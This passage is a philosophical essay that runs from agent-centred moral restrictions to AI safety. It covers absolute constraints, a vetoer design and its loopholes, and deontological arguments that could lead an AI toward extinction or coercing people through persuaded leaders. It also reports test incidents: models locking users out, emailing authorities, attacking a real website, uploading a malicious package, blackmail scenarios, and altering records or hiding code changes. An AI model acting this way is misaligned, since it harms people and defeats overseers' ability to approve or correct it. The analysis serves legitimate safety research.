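Kamm's restriction also permits some drastic optimal acts, even below any threshold. She holds that you may not push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people, but you may divert the trolley onto a side-track where it will kill one. Roughly, a greater good may itself cause a lesser harm, but you may not harm someone as a means to that good. Voorhoeve asks why we should not raise our status further by forbidding the diversion too. Kamm says that we cannot give ourselves a status, because what we are determines our status.

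That answer weakens the argument for restrictions. A ban on diverting the trolley would make us more inviolable. If we may not infer from this that diverting it is wrong, we cannot infer from the same kind of fact that the doctor may not lock up the sixth family. We need to know what about people makes them inviolable in some ways but not in others. Kamm suspects that it has something to do with being rational, but she admits that she cannot yet say what it is. Without that explanation, calling the families inviolable largely repeats the claim that the doctor may not lock them up.

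### A different ranking for each agent

A restriction can also be built into the ranking of outcomes if each agent has her own ranking. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, proposes that an act is permissible if and only if the agent has no available alternative whose prospect she ought to prefer. The doctor may have reason to care about the total number of imprisonments, but she should care more about not imprisoning anyone herself.

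Suppose we add a penalty of 50 for each imprisonment to the 10 units the family loses. If the penalty applies no matter who does the imprisoning, the doctor has to lock up one family to prevent five other imprisonments. If in her ranking it applies only to imprisonments she carries out, she has to refuse.

| | Doctor locks up one family | Doctor refuses and neighbours lock up five |
|---|---|---|
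| Loss to the families | −10 | −50 |
| Same penalty for every imprisonment | −60 | −300 |
| Penalty only for the doctor's own | −60 | −50 |

Each neighbour's ranking likewise penalizes his own act, so the same restriction applies to all of them. Because the penalty is finite, the restriction also has a threshold. If seven neighbours were about to lock up seven families, refusing would score −70 and the doctor would have to act. Portmore accepts this kind of result. He thinks someone ought to commit one murder if it is the only way to prevent, say, hundreds of murders by others.

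Portmore's theory answers the charge that restrictions are irrational. The doctor chooses the act that best achieves the ends she ought to have, so she is not defeating her own purpose. The theory also handles Kamm's bomb case. The bomber wronged the five by treating them as mere means when he planted the bomb, and nothing he does now can change that. He has to decide whether to treat a sixth person the same way, and by his own ranking he should not.

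Portmore thinks that promises support an agent-focused account. Joe has promised to help three friends move, but he can keep only his promise to Mark or his promises to Bill and Frank. It seems he should break the promise to Mark. But he should not break it so that someone else, David, can keep two promises to Bill and Frank. If the restriction came only from Mark's inviolability, Joe would have to keep his promise to Mark in both cases. This is good evidence about promises, though a restriction on imprisonment may have a different basis.

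The theory still has to explain why the doctor ought to prefer five imprisonments by her neighbours to one by her. Portmore argues that people are ends in themselves, so we must respect them and should therefore aim not to treat them as mere means. But the five other families deserve the same respect. To explain why the doctor's own conduct takes priority, Portmore appeals to Williams's view that people are more responsible for what they do than for what others do. Scheffler had already rejected that view as a justification because it is the belief the restriction expresses.

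Even if Portmore is right, his restriction on treating people as mere means does not cover every drastic act. As he defines it, you treat someone as a means if you intend her presence, participation or destruction to contribute to your end. You treat her as a *mere* means if she also has not freely given informed consent and can reasonably refuse it. She can reasonably refuse if, for example, she threatens nobody and has at least as much to lose as anyone else. The rich uncle meets this description, because his nephew needs him dead to get the money and the uncle has as much to lose as any of the ten strangers.

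The infected families do not meet this condition, because the doctor does not need them for anything and would be just as satisfied if they had never come to the town. They also threaten other people, though through no fault of their own. A theory can therefore contain a strong restriction against using people and still permit her to lock these families in to stop the disease. To forbid that, the theory would need a restriction on coercion itself that protects even people who endanger others.

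## Would built-in restrictions keep a capable AI from drastic acts?

A developer can train the town's health system never to lock families in, even if philosophers haven't justified a restriction on coercion. The reason for the rule need not be moral either. We may be unsure of the system's aims or how well it judges outcomes, and a ban limits the damage if its aims or judgment are worse than we hoped.

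### The case for absolute constraints

Barrington (2023) argues in *Absolutist AI* for constraints that forbid certain acts however much good they would do. He sets aside whether absolutism is true as a moral theory and describes four safety advantages of such constraints.

A constraint can act as a failsafe. Suppose that an AI system, Aidan, wants to kill millions of innocent people. Either we would want Aidan to do this, or its goals have gone wrong. We are so unlikely to want it that Aidan's wish to kill is strong evidence that its goals are faulty. As an illustration, say there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Aidan wants to kill because we would want it to, and a 1 in 50 chance that it wants to kill because of a fault. If we learn that Aidan wants to kill, the chance of a fault is 20 in 21, or about 95 per cent.

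The argument for this failsafe is strongest for acts that almost nobody would ever want an AI to do, and weaker for less extreme ones. Suppose we would want the health system to lock families in during one outbreak in ten. The system always recognizes these cases, but it also wrongly favours locking families in during one outbreak in fifty. Five out of six of its proposals to lock people in would then be correct. A ban might still be worthwhile if wrongful imprisonments are much worse than missed quarantines, but its defender would have to show that they are.

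A constraint can also help when the system is right about which outcome is best. Barrington discusses "super-beneficiaries", possible future beings who would turn resources into well-being much more efficiently than humans do. The resources that make a hundred people happy might make a million of these beings ten times happier. Replacing us would count as an improvement for a system that maximized well-being, and a hybrid theory would permit the system to do it if that led to the best available outcome.

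Developers could try to prevent drastic acts by training the system to believe that humans are worth more than any number of super-beneficiaries. Barrington thinks this is risky, because a capable system will draw further conclusions from a false belief. It might decide that human DNA makes us so valuable, and replace us with many unconscious creatures that share it. A constraint avoids this problem because it limits what the system may do without changing how it ranks outcomes.

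Barrington's third advantage of constraints concerns learning. Many AI systems learn by trial and error, and some errors are too serious to make even once. A constraint stops a system from trying them and rules out little of value, since such acts are hardly ever optimal.

The fourth is *corrigibility*, which means a system lets its developers change its goals or shut it down. Researchers have tried to make systems indifferent to whether anyone presses the shutdown button, but this indifference is very hard to achieve. On Barrington's approach, the system may prefer that nobody press the button, but it has a duty not to interfere and a duty to comply if somebody does. These duties would remove the permission that a pure-cost prerogative gave a system with interests to prevent its own shutdown if M was high enough.

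### How much risk may a constrained system take?

Almost anything the health system does has a tiny chance of getting somebody imprisoned. If the ban covered every such risk, the system could do almost nothing. But a ban that covered only acts certain to imprison people would let the system take enormous risks of imprisoning them.

Barrington's solution gives each act two scores. The first measures how seriously we should expect the act to violate the system's duties, and the second measures its expected value. The system rounds the first score to the nearest multiple of some number n, so very small risks count as zero. It then ranks acts by the rounded score and uses the second only to break ties.

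Suppose each imprisonment counts as 1 and n is 0.1. A public warning about the disease has a 2 per cent chance of leading frightened neighbours to lock up one family. Its expected score is 0.02, which rounds to zero, so the system may issue the warning if it does enough good. If the same 2 per cent chance applied to a hundred families being locked up, the expected score would be 2, and the system would have to choose something safer. A rule that ignored every probability below 5 per cent would treat the two warnings alike.

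But small risks add up. If the system issued a thousand warnings of the first kind, we should expect about twenty imprisonments. Barrington suggests that an agent should round more finely once it has taken some risks. If a system had many copies, each would presumably have to count the risks the others take as well.

Rounding also produces odd verdicts when the agent lacks information. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the first chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will result in many other deaths. If any other chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. If Ronnie knew which chamber was loaded, he would have to refrain, because pulling the trigger would either kill Amber or scare her for no reason.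 But he doesn't know, so the 1 per cent risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he ought to pull the trigger if enough lives are at stake.

Barrington replies that this is not irrational by an absolutist's own standards. That may be so, but it gives a constrained agent a reason to avoid finding things out. If Ronnie checked the revolver first, he would certainly not pull the trigger, and many people might die. Similarly, the health system might do more good if it didn't find out whether its plan would get anyone locked up. Its designers would need to give it a duty to investigate as well as to refrain.

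Barrington suggests building such a system from two separately trained parts. The first proposes whatever plan would earn the most reward. The second, the vetoer, blocks any plan with too high a risk of violating a duty. The first part can act only through the vetoer, so it learns to stop proposing plans that the vetoer will block.

A capable AI might also learn which harmful plans the vetoer fails to recognize. Barrington accepts that a badly worded constraint leaves loopholes, and gives the example of a system forbidden to kill people that makes them so miserable they kill themselves. A health system that could not lock doors might cancel the food deliveries of any family that went outside.

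### Could rules against harm recommend extinction?

Developers could give a system a complete deontological theory instead of a list of banned acts, since such theories already contain strong rules against harm. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024), argues that this would not make a powerful system safe, because the system could faithfully follow a respectable moral theory and still endanger everyone.

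His main example is the view that the reasons against harming people are much stronger, though not infinitely stronger, than the reasons for giving them similar benefits. The ban with a threshold was a rule of this kind, because the doctor could not lock the families in unless the rest of the town gained at least five times what the families lost. D'Alessandro derives a surprising conclusion from this asymmetry:

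1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will experience both pains and pleasures.
2. Causing pains is a way of harming, and causing pleasures is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The benefits a child can expect from her life are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So having children is wrong.

This conclusion is called *anti-natalism*. Its best-known defender, David Benatar, relies on the claim that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro's version needs a much weaker claim. Suppose an ordinary life contains 100 units of good and 40 of bad. Most people would call it well worth living, but the good is only 2.5 times the bad, which is below the threshold of five, so the rule that protects the infected families would forbid everyone in the town from having children.

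One option is to lower the threshold. D'Alessandro considers giving harms only twice the weight of benefits, which would permit people to have children with ordinary lives. But it would also permit the doctor to lock the families in, because the rest of the town gains 2.25 times what the families lose. D'Alessandro's own worry is that the theory looks more like consequentialism the closer harms and benefits are to equal weight.

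It seems better to deny that having a child is harmful in the sense that matters. If the doctor locks a family in, they are worse off than they would have been, but a child with an ordinary life is not, because otherwise she would never have existed. However, this reply seems to apply equally to a child whose life is certain to be terrible, and most people think it would be wrong to create her. A deontologist who uses the reply therefore needs some other objection to creating miserable people.

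D'Alessandro adds that anti-natalists can argue from consent. Many rights-based theories forbid seriously harming people without their consent, and nobody can consent to being born. This argument, too, depends on whether being born with an ordinary life counts as a harm.

### The paralysis argument

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill have used similar premises to argue that deontologists should do as little as possible. Their argument, as D'Alessandro presents it, adds the common belief that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

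Suppose the health system sends an ambulance across town. The ambulance holds up traffic, so some couples get home a few minutes late and conceive different children than they otherwise would have. The system has then helped to cause everything that happens to those children and their descendants, including a great deal of suffering. It has also helped to cause many benefits, but these are probably not dramatically greater than the harms. By the asymmetry between harm and benefit, sending the ambulance was wrong. If the system had left it in the garage, people would still have suffered, but the system would only have allowed their suffering, which is less bad. The same reasoning applies to anything else the system might do, so it should do nothing.

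Mogensen and MacAskill want to press deontologists to revise their theory or accept that improving the long-term future is extremely important, not to persuade them to stay in bed. D'Alessandro thinks the right answer to the argument comes from the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, who holds that when an act does not increase anyone's risk of harm, as judged beforehand, the reason against causing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. Nobody can identify anyone whose prospects are worse because the ambulance set out, but the patient's prospects are much worse if it doesn't.

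If Unruh is right, the paralysis argument fails. But D'Alessandro worries about systems that have learned the simple asymmetry without the qualification. People usually start to doubt their favourite theory when they notice that it recommends extinction, but D'Alessandro warns that we can't rely on AI systems to do the same. Systems that learn from human writing may well acquire some of our common sense along with our theories, but it would be rash to rely heavily on that.

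### From refusing to intervening

An anti-natalist health system might refuse to run the fertility clinic, which would annoy its users but wouldn't be drastic. On the usual view, restrictions limit what an agent may do herself and don't require her to prevent other people from doing it. D'Alessandro therefore has to explain why a system that thought having children was wrong would interfere with anyone else, and he suggests two possible reasons.

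The system might be trying to prevent its own future wrongs. Suppose it expects people to use it to settle other galaxies and create at least 10^23 new beings. If it wants to commit as few wrongs as possible over its lifetime, it might painlessly kill the roughly 10^10 people alive now before they can make it help. Several philosophers hold that we should violate a few rights now if we must to avoid violating many more later. Kamm holds that a bomber may not kill a sixth person even to stop his own bomb from killing five, which implies that the system may not kill anyone for this purpose. But a system that agreed with her might still think it permissible to sterilize everyone by non-lethal means.

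This first reason also assumes that the system would regard its successors' acts as its own. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it with a slightly modified version that has no objection to creating people. D'Alessandro compares the system to someone who learns that brain surgery will turn her into a murderous sadist. She would presumably feel responsible for preventing the murders. He admits that it is less clear whether the system would feel the same responsibility if its successor were a separate copy.

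The system might also care about what everyone else does. Someone who thinks it is wrong for her to kill will usually prefer that other people don't kill either. An anti-natalist system would prefer that people stopped having children, and could pursue this by any means its rules allowed. Almost any moral view permits persuasion. If the system were extremely persuasive, it might need to convince only a few leaders, who could then coerce everyone else. A ban on manipulation might not prevent this, because it is hard to distinguish manipulation from skilful persuasion.

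The second possibility seems more serious, because it doesn't depend on anti-natalism or any unusual view about future wrongs. Suppose the health system's only goal is the town's health, and it may not lock anyone in. It can still persuade the mayor to lock the families in. A restriction on the system's own acts doesn't stop it from getting other people to do the same things, unless the restriction covers that too.

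D'Alessandro also discusses John Taurek's view that the number of people harmed makes no moral difference. One version settles conflicts by a lottery weighted by the number of people on each side. If a system had to choose between human extinction and the loss of half the population, the lottery would leave a one in three chance of extinction.

A designer could add absolute safety rules to any moral theory, so that the system does whatever the theory recommends among the safe acts. D'Alessandro replies that such rules face the problem of risk, which Barrington tries to solve with rounding. D'Alessandro also asks what a system should do if its moral theory requires it to promote anti-natalism and its safety rules forbid it.

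The second objection seems less serious if the safety rules take priority and only forbid things. The system can then rule out the forbidden acts and choose from the rest, as the doctor did under the ban on locking people in. But if one safety rule required the system to prevent deaths and another forbade it to imprison anyone, it might be unable to obey both in the outbreak. A set of absolute rules is much safer if the system can always obey all of them by declining to act.

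### Banning acts, capping impact and asking permission

Satisficing and quantilizing change how a system chooses among the acts open to it. A designer can instead remove some of those acts, mainly by banning types of act, capping the total impact the system may have, or requiring it to get human approval first.

A ban on locking people in protects the families no matter how much the town would gain. It gives up the 50 units of good by which locking them in beats persuasion. But designers have to think of each drastic act in advance. If they ban imprisonment and forget about theft, the system may secretly take a resident's savings to pay for medicine.

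A cap on impact does not require a list. Suppose we measure an act's impact by adding up the sizes of everyone's gains and losses, compared with the system staying out. If persuading the families benefits the rest of the town by 30 units and does not affect the families themselves, its impact is 30. Locking them in makes the families 40 units worse off and the rest of the town 120 units better off, so its impact is 160. A cap of 100 would therefore allow the system to persuade them but not to lock them in.

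But the same cap would forbid a voluntary vaccination campaign that benefited the town by 200 units and harmed nobody. A cap of 30 that counted only losses would permit the vaccinations and still forbid locking the families in. Neither cap would protect the savings of someone in Sophie's position. The secret transfer harms her by 12 units, which is within the cap on losses, and benefits others by 60, for a total impact of 72, which is within the first cap. If each copy of the system had its own cap, a million copies could each rob one person without exceeding it.

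The result also depends on the starting point for the comparison. If the system took over a quarantine that someone else had started, unlocking the doors might have an impact of 160, and the cap would require it to keep the families imprisoned.

A system that needs approval, say from the town council, does not have to recognize drastic acts itself. The council can stop an act that no designer foresaw and approve a large one that is harmless. But this protects the families only if the council wants to protect them. If the council orders the system to lock them in, a purely deferential system will obey. The council may also depend on the system for information, so a persuasive system could get approval for nearly anything. And people who have to review hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

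| Act | Ban on locking people in | Cap of 100 on total impact | Council approval required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the families in without asking | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lock the families in on the council's orders | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Secretly take one resident's savings | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Vaccinate volunteers before the council can meet | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

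A designer could require every act to pass all three tests, but this would forbid everything in the table, including the vaccinations. A ban on coercion and a need for approval, without the cap, would still prevent the three harmful acts. The vaccinations would have to wait for the council, and people might die during the delay, but the council could eventually permit them.

Approval has another advantage for acts that are hard to reverse. D'Alessandro argues that when safety and a system's moral judgement conflict over catastrophic risks, we should put safety first, partly because we can usually undo a safety measure but cannot undo extinction. If the council wrongly delays a quarantine for a day, it can order one tomorrow, though some people may have caught the disease by then. But there may be no council left to correct a system that wrongly seizes control of the town.

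### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The companies that build the most capable systems publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its constitution for the Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic mostly asks for good judgement but also sets a short list of hard constraints. According to Fortune (2026), one is that Claude must never give meaningful assistance with a bioweapons attack.

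These constraints limit what Claude does and are not goals for it to promote. Claude must never help with a bioweapons attack, but the constraint does not require it to do whatever would prevent one. Since Claude can always refuse, it can always obey all the hard constraints at once, although, according to the constitution, a refusal may be wrong for other reasons. Claude should also keep to a constraint even if it expects that doing so will lead its developers to retrain it to break one later. This directly answers the first of D'Alessandro's two possibilities, because it forbids Claude to break a rule now to prevent its own future violations.

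The constitution tells Claude to raise concerns or decline to take part rather than do something more drastic on its own. It allows that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without authorization could be justified in principle, once other options have run out. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because Claude's judgement is not yet good enough and mistakes would do serious harm.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the firmest principles, or red lines, are the company's own commitments about what people may use its models for. OpenAI completely reorganized the document in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged.

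OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists harm minimization as one of five basic values. As Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes it, this means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's own actions. That is different from an instruction to reduce the amount of harm in the world. In March 2026, OpenAI had explained that benefiting humanity was the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command, which settles whether the Spec, OpenAI, a developer or a user has the final say. OpenAI reasoned that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, the company would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

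The Spec contains something like each of the three added structures. Besides the red lines, it has a principle about controlling and communicating side effects, which is closer to a limit on impact. Mowshowitz regrets that the new version lets users override this principle, which they could not do before. Under another rule, which users cannot override, models must treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

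The Spec also relies heavily on deference. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. A model can satisfy the last of these by doing nothing, but it has to act to make risks visible. Refusing therefore does not always comply with the Spec, although the Spec requires a warning here, not an intervention.

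Two other passages apply to a system that would persuade the mayor to do what the system itself may not do. According to Mowshowitz, the new version says that models should not get around prohibitions by delegation or indirect action. It also says that a model that privately decides "what future society should choose" undermines human agency. A model that followed both passages would not campaign for quarantine or extinction.

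None of these firmest rules was written with the outbreak in mind. A ban on helping with bioweapons does not settle whether the health system may lock up four families on the council's orders. For protection against drastic acts on this smaller scale, the families depend on the system's judgement, the law, and whoever instructs the system.

### What have models done without being asked?

Rules can fail to prevent a drastic act because they permit it or because the system breaks them. Better rules would fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

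Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes an early example of unrequested intervention. Testers gave Opus 4 evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, access to a command line, and a prompt telling it to take initiative, act boldly, or something similar. The model often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement about the wrongdoing.

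The test does not establish that the model acted for the general good, though it looks that way. The prompt encouraged boldness, and a model might send the same emails because it took that as an instruction. The case is also closer to the first kind of failure than the second, since the prompt did not clearly forbid what the model did. The constitution's later instruction to rule out unauthorized whistleblowing supplies the missing prohibition.

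The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes more recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that released products have.

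If a model believes it is in a simulation, a rule against attacking real companies won't stop it. It may be trying to obey the rule but be wrong about the facts, like a doctor who locks up a healthy family after a faulty test. But such a mistake does not fully explain what happened. In a follow-up assessment published in September 2026, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely, and still took offensive actions.

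Anthropic concluded that the behaviour was misaligned but narrow. The models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, sometimes tried to stop, and never concealed evidence or coordinated with other agents. Nothing suggests that they thought they were doing what was best overall. They went too far in pursuing an assigned task, so a rule against promoting the general good would have made no difference. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but judging by the edited transcript, a model can recognize the danger and go ahead anyway.

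Researchers have also looked for cases in which models break the rules they are given. In earlier tests, Anthropic found that leading models took harmful actions in invented scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. The company has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In the summer of 2026, it published new case studies of models that acted against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Some altered records or hid a change to a program's code. These cases show that models can act this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

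Concealment is especially troubling for a system that relies on approval, because the council can't refuse permission for something the health system hides. A rule requiring the system to ask works only to the extent that the system follows it. Controls outside the system hold up better against disobedience. The town could keep the health system disconnected from every door lock and leave the keys with people, which would work whether or not the system followed its instructions.
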